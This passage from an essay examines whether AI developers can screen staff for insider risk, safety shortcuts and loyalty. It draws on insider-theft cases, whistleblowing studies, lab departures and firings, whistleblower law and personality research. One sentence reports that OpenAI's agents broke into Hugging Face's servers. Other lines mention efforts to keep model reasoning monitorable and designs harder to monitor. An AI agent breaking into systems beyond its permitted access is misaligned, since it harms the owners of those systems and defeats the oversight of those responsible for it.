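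Averages alone do not give a false alarm rate, because the rate also depends on how widely scores vary. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in each group and the company of 5,000 investigates everyone who scores above 40. The company would investigate about 29 harmless people if the standard deviation were 10 points and about 520 if it were 20. In both cases it would find about four of the five offenders. Measuring the real rate would require scoring a whole workforce in advance.

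### Why organizations miss warnings

Even an accurate warning is useless if nobody acts on it. The nuclear security specialists Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collected failures of this kind in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They advise organizations not to assume that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere, that background checks will solve them, or that staff will read warning signs correctly.

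Catching trouble early is difficult partly because people find it unpleasant and risky to report a colleague. A supervisor can avoid a dispute by writing a bland evaluation, which leaves the problem to the next supervisor. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Colleagues and supervisors had heard him defend violent extremism, but his official evaluations praised him, and the Army promoted him and moved him to a new post.

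Shaw and Sellers describe similar obstacles. Employees may fear retaliation, worry about ruining someone's career, or think that management favors that person. Privacy rules and divisions between offices can also leave each manager with only part of the information. In about one in five of the financial-sector attacks in the table, coworkers had specific information about the offender's plans or activities. Those cases didn't require anyone to make predictions from personality or debts, only a coworker to report what they knew and a manager to take it seriously.

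Bunn and Sagan also warn against assuming that employees follow security rules, or that only malicious acts matter. These two warnings are the most relevant to safety shortcuts, because staff may bypass a rule they find slow or pointless without wishing to harm anyone. But Bunn and Sagan's evidence has the same weakness as the offender studies, because they chose famous failures, and an organization that heeds a warning in time rarely becomes a famous case. Their lessons describe well how organizations fail but don't show how often.

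### Linwei Ding and Google's secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the data centers that train large AI models. According to the indictment, starting in May 2022 he copied confidential material into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, a method that helped him avoid immediate detection. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 500 files. During that year a Chinese startup offered him a job as its chief technology officer and he founded his own AI company in China, but he didn't tell Google about either.

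Google noticed a problem when Ding uploaded more files in December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. On about December 29, Google learned that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing. It locked his laptop, searched his older network records and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Security footage showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge to make him appear to be in the office while he was in China.

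Google used the logs to reconstruct the theft, but they did not stop it. Google also let three weeks pass between first questioning Ding and searching his older records, a fairly clear case of the inadequate investigation that Shaw and Sellers describe. The early steps of their model fit this case less well. The indictment contains no sign of a psychiatric disorder or a history of rule-breaking, and the closest it comes to a source of stress is an attractive job offer. His undisclosed second job would have been a much better warning than anything about his personality.

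In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft verdict but threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge thought the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want to make money from that government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

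In September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). A more careful thief might have gone undetected for longer.

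### The recording device at OpenAI

Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He is presumed innocent, and a court has ordered him to remain in custody (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*).

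Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) relays the prosecutors' account. Cameras showed the engineer near the room on several dates, though he had no permission to use it. On October 5 he went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag left in another room and found his wallet beside a similar recorder. Before the first recorder was installed, he had allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars.

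OpenAI found this recorder much faster than Google found Ding's uploads. But prosecutors say staff found the device itself, and the public record doesn't show that the searches had drawn attention to anyone beforehand. Employees routinely look up meeting rooms and calendars, so a program that treated such searches as suspicious would mostly flag assistants, recruiters and people organizing events.

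A stronger warning may have existed outside the company's logs. The engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). But a program that flagged such contact would also raise false alarms, because AI engineers get many job offers, some from abroad.

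In the same article, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that employees had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories. In August 2026, before anyone found the recorder, an executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve security infrastructure.

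These accounts come from unnamed people, some of whom may be surer of their warnings now than they were at the time. The warnings were also about weak controls rather than a suspicious colleague, so they could not have identified the engineer. But a company can respond to such warnings by restricting access to files, without predicting who would steal them. Researchers cited in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) draw a similar lesson and call for tighter limits on what staff can access.

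### Why a skipped test looks like ordinary work

Ding's uploads put files where they did not belong, and the recorder did not belong in the room. The engineer in the launch example leaves no comparable trace. She logs in from her own desk, opens a test she has permission to open, and records a result, as she does most weeks. Even her speed is normal, because everyone on her team is closing tasks quickly before the launch.

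Software that looks for unusual behavior might flag a careful employee rather than one who cuts corners. Suppose he doubts a test result, stays until two in the morning and downloads the full test logs to check it. A thief might also work odd hours and copy a large amount of sensitive data.

Martin and Mercer define an insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, which is broad enough to include the engineer. The critical path model fits her less well. Shaw and Sellers write that normal, well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts, but her act is not hostile, and she may be well adjusted. She is under stress before the launch, but so is the rest of her team. The model's developers also treat anger and blame as especially important signs, which are more likely to appear in a colleague who objects to the launch than in someone trying to make it succeed.

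The third step could still help. If she closed two alarms in the spring without reading them, that is a better warning than her debts or drinking, because it is the same kind of conduct. But it enters the program only if her manager reports it, and a manager who is pleased that the alarms are gone probably won't.

Automatically comparing her report with the logs would catch her false pass, but a check like that would be much harder to write for work that requires judgment. If the engineer has to review 400 of a model's answers and reports finding nothing worrying, the logs may show that she opened all 400, but they can't show whether she read them properly.

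## Would screening keep out the people who speak up?

Computer logs may not show that a reviewer skimmed 400 answers instead of reading them, but a colleague at the next desk may know. The company then depends on that colleague to tell someone. Researchers call this whistleblowing, which they define as a current or former member of an organization disclosing wrongdoing there to someone who can act on it. Most of them count reports to a manager as well as reports to a regulator or newspaper. If screening left a company with fewer people willing to report wrongdoing, it could make the company less safe even while keeping out a few people who cut corners.

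### Who reports wrongdoing

People are more likely to say they would report wrongdoing than to report it. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing correlated more strongly with whether people said they would report than with whether they had done so.

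*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) cites an experiment in which participants could comply with an unethical request from the experimenter, refuse it or report it to an ethics committee. Of the 149 participants, 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported it. When researchers asked 138 other people what they would do, only 4% expected to comply. So interviewers will learn very little by asking applicants whether they would report a colleague's false test result.

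Reporting is more common in some other settings. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer, 2024) cites surveys from a military base and the Australian public sector. Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016) ran a laboratory game in which students playing managers could keep money meant for charity. Students playing their employees could report them, but reporting cost both players money.

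| Who could report | What they faced | Share who reported |
|---|---|---|
| US federal employees | Illegal or wasteful activity at their agency | 47% |
| Australian public sector staff | Wrongdoing in their organization | 39% |
| Students in the laboratory game | A manager who kept the charity's money | 38% |
| Employees of a military base | Problems such as mismanagement, safety failings or discrimination | 26% |
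| Participants in the experiment | An unethical request | 9% |

In every case, fewer than half of the people reported the wrongdoing. The rates are not strictly comparable, because the wrongdoing and the ways of reporting it differed.

Personality explains little about who speaks up. In *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions*, Fischer and Gollwitzer (2025) measured the six HEXACO traits, including Honesty-Humility, in 724 people. A week later, they asked participants to imagine being a doctor in an overcrowded hospital that discharges patients very early. The six traits together explained 3% of the variation in who chose to disclose the practice. That is equivalent to a correlation of about .17, close to the .15 between integrity tests and employee records, though the decision here was hypothetical.

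Smaller studies gave conflicting results. In the table that Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer compiled, Honesty-Humility has a correlation of .30 with reporting in the charity game but .02 in the experiment with the unethical request. Only about 14 people reported in that experiment, so it could easily have missed a real relationship. The charity game, like the bribery game, tempted players with money, so Honesty-Humility may predict reporting unusually well there.

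Demographics are no better a guide to who will speak up. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia and found that gender, rank and length of service had no significant effect on reporting. But in the 2005 meta-analysis, women and long-serving employees were somewhat more likely to report.

### Loyalty and fear

Dungan and colleagues' own evidence comes from a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. About 3,770 of them had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the previous year. Of these, 1,764 reported it to someone who could act, 1,312 told nobody, and most of the rest told only friends, relatives or coworkers.

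The researchers compared those who reported with those who told nobody across 14 possible influences. Concern for people outside the organization had the strongest link with reporting. They measured it with statements such as "Making a difference in society means more to me than personal achievements". Silence was linked with loyalty, which here meant worrying that a report might get someone in trouble, damage the agency's reputation or spoil relations with coworkers.

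Neither effect was large. In the group the researchers compared, 57% had reported wrongdoing. Other things equal, one extra point of concern for others on a five-point scale would raise that to about 64%, while one extra point of loyalty on a four-point scale would lower it to about 54%. The loyalty effect became marginal once the researchers accounted for how costly and frequent the wrongdoing was.

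The employees answered these questions after deciding whether to report, and those who stayed silent may later prefer to explain their silence as loyalty. But a more controlled online study by Dungan and colleagues supported the link with moral concerns. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) also describe five earlier studies of conflicts between fairness and loyalty. In those studies, people who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report, and prompting people to think about fairness increased actual reporting in an online marketplace.

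It is unclear how much of this applies to AI staff, because about 60% of the wrongdoing in the federal survey was waste and only 4% was tolerating a danger to public health or safety. An engineer who sees a colleague falsely record a test as passed may feel more urgency than an official who sees a badly managed contract. But he may also feel more loyalty, because he knows the colleague and wants the launch to succeed.

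The studies conflict on how much fear of retaliation discourages reporting. In Oelrich's survey, it discouraged reporting about four times as strongly among people who had faced a real case of fraud or corruption as among people imagining one, although the difference disappeared in one of his stricter comparisons. Dungan and colleagues found that fear predicted whether people said they would report wrongdoing but had no significant effect on whether they had reported it. The conflict may come from how the surveys asked about fear. Oelrich asked people with a real case what they had feared at the time, while the federal survey used by Dungan and colleagues asked everyone to imagine seeing wrongdoing tomorrow.

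Fear of retaliation for speaking up is often justified. In their research review *What Happens After Whistleblowing?*, Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues (2025) found that studies often describe significant harm to the person who spoke up. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran concluded that the circumstances of a case probably best predict whether retaliation follows. An employer therefore can't expect to prevent retaliation by hiring a particular type of person.

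### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products. The same month, the company's exit agreements became public. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned if he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. He refused, and the company backed down after the press reported the terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision.

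In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks the signatories feared were legal.

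Sayidali and colleagues also describe a later dispute, in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and even if OpenAI did fire her for her objections, she would have great difficulty proving it.

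### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He accuses both companies of caring more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Neither company responded immediately, but Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

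Coxon gave up money to leave Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he had been there for four months and that his equity would have vested after six. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so he still had a financial stake in the industry.

He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His resignation therefore reflected an insider's prediction about how the company would act under pressure.

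Some colleagues who stayed agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). New York's City Council speaker asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on October 5 alongside representatives of the big AI companies (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

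### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At about the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The news came out on October 1. On October 9, the company said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

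OpenAI has not published the details. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. The company did not connect the firings to METR, the evaluation group it had asked to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company.

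The three gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and published it on October 8 (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

Korbak was the technical contact for METR during that investigation. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and he believes that communicating with METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for such investigations during this one, and he tried to follow them as they stood.

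Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by human monitors. The letter says he coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared among her own in her inbox. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

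All three deny being the source of a September article in The Information about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their own work, and that the way OpenAI handled the firings has made former colleagues afraid to speak.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can share information in good faith and still break a rule, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. To judge the case, an outsider would need the written policies, the messages and some idea of how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons for withholding details about former staff, so its silence isn't evidence that it has no details to give.

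### Objectors and corner-cutters are different groups

These cases show who objected, but not who cut safety corners. None of the objectors has been publicly accused of skipping or falsifying a safety test, but the evidence does not support the conclusion that objectors are the conscientious employees and everyone else is a risk.

Employees who say nothing in public may have complained to their managers or quietly got a problem fixed. They may also think the company is handling the risks well, fear losing their jobs, or be waiting for equity to vest. Researchers have no record of most of these people's views, and the few famous cases come from companies with thousands of staff. Many employees also object without resigning. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which 394 OpenAI employees signed.

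An objector could also cut corners. An engineer who thinks the company should stop training new models may regard its tests as a formality and close alarms without reading them, while a colleague who has never criticized the company may wait for every test to finish. To find out whether objectors are more careful, a researcher would have to check both groups' recorded test results against the computer logs. Nobody is known to have done this.

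### What a loyalty screen would do

A developer that has had leaks might reasonably want loyal, discreet staff. To screen for them, it could give applicants a questionnaire about commitment to the company, ask former employers whether they were team players, or look for past disputes. The federal survey suggests such a screen would favor people who stay silent about wrongdoing.

A questionnaire alone would probably not be very effective at keeping out people who speak up, because personality scores predict who would object about as poorly as they predict who cuts corners. Suppose half of all applicants would report a shortcut if they saw one, and the company rejects the half whose scores make them most likely to report. If the correlation between scores and reporting is .17, about 45% of the people it hires would still report. If three colleagues notice a false pass and decide independently,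 the chance that at least one reports it falls from about 88% to 83%, which is a real but small loss.

A company could exclude objectors much more reliably by their past actions, for example by turning down anyone who has signed an open letter, refused an exit agreement or criticized a former employer. It is unknown whether any developer has such a rule, and objectors can find work in the industry. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. But even without a formal rule, the result could be much the same over several years if managers promote people who never cause trouble and dismiss those who do.

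The conflict could also arise from how a screening study defines misconduct. Suppose a developer counts every breach of its information policy as misconduct and looks for test scores that predict it. An engineer who sells secrets to a competitor and an engineer who sends worrying test results to an outside evaluator would both count as offenders. If the second is more common, the company could end up with a screening test that mainly identifies people who take safety concerns outside their team. The test's statistics would still look good, because it would be predicting the breaches the company had recorded.

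Such cases are hard to label fairly. Suppose a colleague notices the engineer's false pass two days before the launch and sends the unfinished test log to METR. He has done his job if it includes briefing METR and the agreement covers the log, but he has disclosed confidential material without permission if the agreement covers only finished results. The company could call the same act a leak or a safety duty, depending on what he had authority to share, and that may be unclear if the company is still writing the rules.

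### Secrets a company may legitimately keep

Employers have a strong argument for confidentiality because some secrets protect the public as well as profits. The log of a dangerous-capability test might contain working instructions for an attack, and a memo about a security weakness would help a thief. An employee who gives such a document to a journalist can do serious harm even if her concern is correct. A company with thousands of staff also can't let each of them decide which confidential files to make public, because some will misjudge the danger and others will have grudges or want to sell the files. It can't rely on the reasons they give either, since Linwei Ding had an innocent explanation for the files he took from Google.

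Dungan and colleagues cite an estimate that whistleblowers may seek some benefit for themselves in nearly half of all cases. A selfish motive gives the employer a reason to check a report, but it does not make the report false.

This reply justifies rules about what staff may disclose and to whom. It is a much weaker reason to choose staff for their loyalty, because someone can keep secrets from outsiders and still report a false test result to her manager. Most whistleblowers report internally. In the federal survey, 1,405 of the 1,764 people who reported wrongdoing told only someone inside their agency, and another 272 told people both inside and outside. The other 87, about 5%, told only people outside.

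Honest people may even be more inclined to report internally. In Fischer and Gollwitzer's hospital scenario, people who scored high on Honesty-Humility were not significantly more likely to disclose the practice. But among those who did disclose it, high scorers were more likely to choose the hospital's own channels over the media or the authorities. Screening for honesty would therefore not necessarily screen out objectors. Screening for devotion to the company would carry more of that risk.

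Internal reports are useful only if the person who receives them is willing to act. If the head of a launch has decided to release a model without a safety test, an engineer who reports the missing test to him tells him nothing new. She would need to reach someone who can overrule him, such as the board or an outside evaluator allowed to hear from staff. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. A clear rule would also help the company because it is easier to enforce fairly.

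### Which reports the law protects

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but Sayidali and colleagues explain that this protection does not cover employees of private companies. Private-sector workers are protected when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as financial fraud. Most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of lawbreaking. An engineer who believes a model is dangerous may therefore have no protection if releasing it would be legal.

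California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, goes further. It protects staff who disclose a danger only if it could be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It covers employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A salesperson or contractor who saw a falsified test would probably not be covered.

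Members of Congress have proposed broader protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defense bill and extended them to contractors. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues, who favor such laws, consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal but say that all three leave gaps. None had become law when they wrote in August 2026. Lau and colleagues report that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in the Senate in September, when Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

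Even the broader standard might not cover an ordinary shortcut. Suppose the colleague who noticed the false pass reports it to a government agency. The model had failed every task it attempted, so he would struggle to show a substantial and specific danger, let alone a catastrophic one. SB 53 also protects staff who report violations of the act, so he would have a better case if the false record put the company in violation. Otherwise he could have little protection if the company fired him for reporting it, even if he was right that she had falsified a safety record.

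## Does wanting prestige, money or power predict it?

The engineer in the launch example may have recorded the false pass because she wanted her team's admiration, a bonus, authority over other people, or a good launch for a company she believes in. If one of these motives made shortcuts much more likely, a developer could try to measure that motive in staff before letting them sign off on safety tests.

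### Respect and fear

*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes two ways people rise in a group. Prestige is deference that others give freely, while dominance depends on force or the threat of it. In their theory, prestige exists because humans learn by copying. Someone who wants to learn from the best hunter has to spend time near him, so they flatter him and defer to him in return for that access. At an AI company, a researcher has prestige if colleagues bring her their hardest problems, and dominance if they agree with her because she could block their promotions.

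People can gain influence by being feared or by being admired, at least among strangers. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) put 191 students who had never met into 36 groups. Each student privately ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. The groups then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, with a $5 bonus for each member if it scored well. Afterward the students rated one another on statements such as "I am afraid of him/her" and "I respect and admire him/her". Feared students and admired students both pulled the joint ranking closer to their own private one, but the others liked only the students they admired.

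Cheng and colleagues describe dominance and prestige as strategies that anyone can use rather than as types of person. A team leader may frighten one colleague and impress another. An interview score for "wants power" would therefore leave out much of what determines how someone behaves in a particular team.

People still differ in which strategy they prefer. *Dominance and Prestige*, a review by Maner, reports that people who use dominance tend to be aggressive, disagreeable and manipulative, while those who use prestige tend to be conscientious and agreeable and to fear being judged badly. In the experiments it describes, leaders with a strong desire for dominance kept useful information from their groups and shut out a talented member who might have replaced them. They stopped putting themselves first when researchers assured them their position was secure, or when their group was competing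 against another.

Rivalry with another AI developer might make a power-hungry manager focus on the company's success. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the engineer's false pass was also meant to help the company succeed.

### When colleagues admire speed

People who want prestige may put being liked ahead of performance, even though they look like the safer choice. In *To Lead or to Be Liked* (Case, Bae and Maner, 2018), people in charge of a group chose between an option the group preferred and one that promised better performance. Those with a strong desire for prestige tended to choose the popular option when the group would learn of their choice and the better one when the choice was private, so they apparently knew which option was better and gave it up to be liked.

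Suppose the head of a launch wants his team's respect, and the team has been working for months toward a Thursday release. In an open meeting, he may agree to release the model on time even if he would vote for a delay in a secret ballot. If the same team admired people who catch last-minute problems, he could win its respect by postponing. Maner writes that groups differ in the skills and knowledge they respect, so intelligence may count in a university and strength on a sports team.

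A desire for prestige could therefore predict shortcuts in one team and careful work in another. If its correlation with shortcuts were .20 in teams that admire speed and −.20 in an equal number of otherwise similar teams that admire caution, the correlation across the whole company would be zero. The company might then wrongly conclude that the motive did not matter.

The engineer's case is harder to interpret, because her colleagues can see the launch but don't know the record is false. Even on a cautious team, someone who wants to look careful can record a false pass. Case, Bae and Maner studied choices between a popular option and a better one, but did not test whether people who want prestige fake good work when nobody can check it.

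People may also respect someone who knows little about the task at hand. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* reports that neither prestige nor dominance rank was related to task-specific knowledge. If a famous researcher says the last third of a test is a formality, junior staff may believe him even if he has never run such a test.

### Narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy

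Psychologists have much more evidence on three traits they call the "dark triad". Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate others, and psychopathy combines a lack of empathy and remorse with impulsive or antisocial behavior.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 245 samples with 43,907 people. After correction for unreliable measures, the correlation with counterproductive work behavior was .43 for narcissism, .25 for Machiavellianism and .07 for psychopathy. Together, the three traits explained 28% of the variation in this behavior. That is equivalent to a correlation of about .53, higher than any figure for integrity tests that excludes self-reports.

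That combined figure probably overstates the traits' predictive power. In the combined model, psychopathy seemed to make people behave better, which O'Boyle and colleagues thought was most likely a statistical side effect of the overlap between the traits. Law enforcement was also heavily represented, accounting for 60 of the 146 samples that measured misconduct or job performance.

The figure for narcissism, which came from nine samples, has held up worst. Grijalva and Newman (2015), in *Narcissism and counterproductive work behavior*, increased the number to 16 and found a corrected correlation of .48 in published studies but .15 in unpublished ones. Journals may have favored striking results, or the unpublished studies may have been worse. Suppose the company of 5,000 from the earlier example, with a base rate of 10%, flags its 500 most narcissistic staff. About 155 of them would cut a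 corner if the correlation is .48, but only 76 if it is .15, the same as for an integrity test.

Grijalva and Newman also found that one part of narcissism, entitlement and a readiness to exploit people, was associated with more misconduct, while another, a liking for leadership and authority, was associated with less. A screen that rejected everyone who enjoys being in charge could therefore remove some of the better-behaved candidates.

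Later meta-analyses changed the ranking of the three traits. *Portrait of a Workplace Deviant* (Ellen, Alexander and colleagues, 2021) found that the dark traits add to what the Big Five predict. The most important predictors of misconduct against the employer were low conscientiousness, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but not narcissism. *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks* (Roth and Klehe, 2025) pooled 166 samples with 49,350 people and found a substantial link for psychopathy, where O'Boyle and colleagues had found almost none. Most of the effect came from secondary psychopathy, the impulsive and hostile form, and less from the cold and calculating primary form, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*.

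| Trait | Corrected correlation with misconduct in 2012 | What later meta-analyses found |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | .43 | .48 in published studies, .15 in unpublished ones |
| Machiavellianism | .25 | Among the strongest predictors of misconduct against the employer |
| Psychopathy | .07 | A substantially stronger link, mostly for the impulsive form |

Large reviews disagree so much about which trait matters most that a company would be unwise to base a hiring rule on any single trait.

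Nearly all of this research measures misconduct in general, but one study comes a little closer to safety. In *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors*, Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 700 people recruited online on how often they engaged in 11 kinds of misconduct, including ignoring safety procedures and falsifying company records. Dramatic attention-seeking, impulsive risk-taking and passive resistance were the best predictors of overt misconduct. Ordinary traits such as low conscientiousness were better predictors of sloppy work, absence and wasted time. However, participants reported their own behavior, and most of the researchers work for the company that sells the two personality questionnaires used. The safety category also includes acts that endanger only the employee, such as not wearing a helmet.

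The evidence on leaders is similarly limited. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025) combines 24 samples and reports a correlation of .44 between a leader's narcissism and destructive leadership, which mostly means mistreating subordinates. How a launch head treats staff may not predict whether they would release a model without its safety test.

### What misconduct by scientists shows

Academic scientists resemble AI researchers more than police officers do. Many AI researchers trained as scientists, and falsely reporting that a model passed a dangerous-capability test is much like inventing an experimental result. Scientists also compete for prestige through their publications, so if ambition drives people to cheat, studies of scientists should show it.

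Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015) looked for causes of misconduct by comparing the researchers who wrote retracted or corrected papers with those who wrote other papers in the same journals and issues. The sample included 611 papers retracted in 2010 and 2011 and 2,226 corrected papers. Retractions usually follow misconduct, while corrections usually fix honest mistakes, so a cause of misconduct should make retractions more common but not corrections. The paper's title gives its main conclusion: *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage, Not Gender or Pressures to Publish, Affect Scientific Integrity*.

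Productive scientists and those whose papers were often cited were less likely to have a paper retracted and more likely to correct one. So were scientists in countries where the pressure to publish is supposedly highest. Retractions were more common early in a career, in countries without research integrity policies, in places where people find it hard to criticize one another, and in countries that pay scientists cash for publications.

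For *Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices, Research Misconduct and Their Potential Explanatory Factors*, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2022) ran a national survey in which 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands reported on their own conduct over the previous three years. The most serious questions were asked using a method that adds random answers, so that no single yes reveals misconduct. In a simple version, each person secretly rolls a die, says yes on a one, says no on a six, and otherwise tells the truth. If 20% of all answers are yes, the die accounts for 16.7 percentage points of that. The other 3.3 points come from the two thirds who answered truthfully, so the true rate is 5%.

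By this kind of estimate, 4.3% had fabricated data and 4.2% had falsified it. Far more, 51.3%, said they frequently engaged in at least one milder practice. Publication pressure was associated with these milder practices, with an odds ratio of 1.22, so one more unit on the pressure scale would correspond to a rise from the average rate of 51% to about 56%.

Both studies found that junior researchers are at greater risk, but their findings differ on gender and, more importantly, on pressure. Both may be right, since they measured different things. Retractions are rare, and a scientist has to be caught first. The survey linked pressure to everyday practices that almost never lead to a retraction, such as leaving a study's limits out of the paper. Fanelli and colleagues also inferred pressure from a scientist's country and output, while the Dutch researchers asked people how much they felt.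 A successful professor may publish a lot without feeling any pressure. People who admit to poor practices may also blame pressure because it is a more acceptable explanation than laziness.

In the Dutch study, people who believed reviewers would catch them were less likely to have fabricated or falsified anything (odds ratio 0.62). So were people who subscribed to scientific norms, though the association was weaker (0.79).

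The survey also suggests a base rate. If AI staff behaved like Dutch scientists, between 4% and 9% would invent or falsify a result over three years, depending on how many did both, and about half would often do something milder. Only a minority of the invited scientists took part, so the real rates could be higher or lower. The estimate is still better than a guess, and it suggests that outright falsification may be more common than espionage.

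Neither study shows that wanting prestige predicts cheating. Fanelli and colleagues studied how successful scientists were, and a scientist who badly wants fame may or may not be successful. Scientists also usually cheat to help their own careers, whereas the engineer's false pass helps the launch more than her reputation.

### Money

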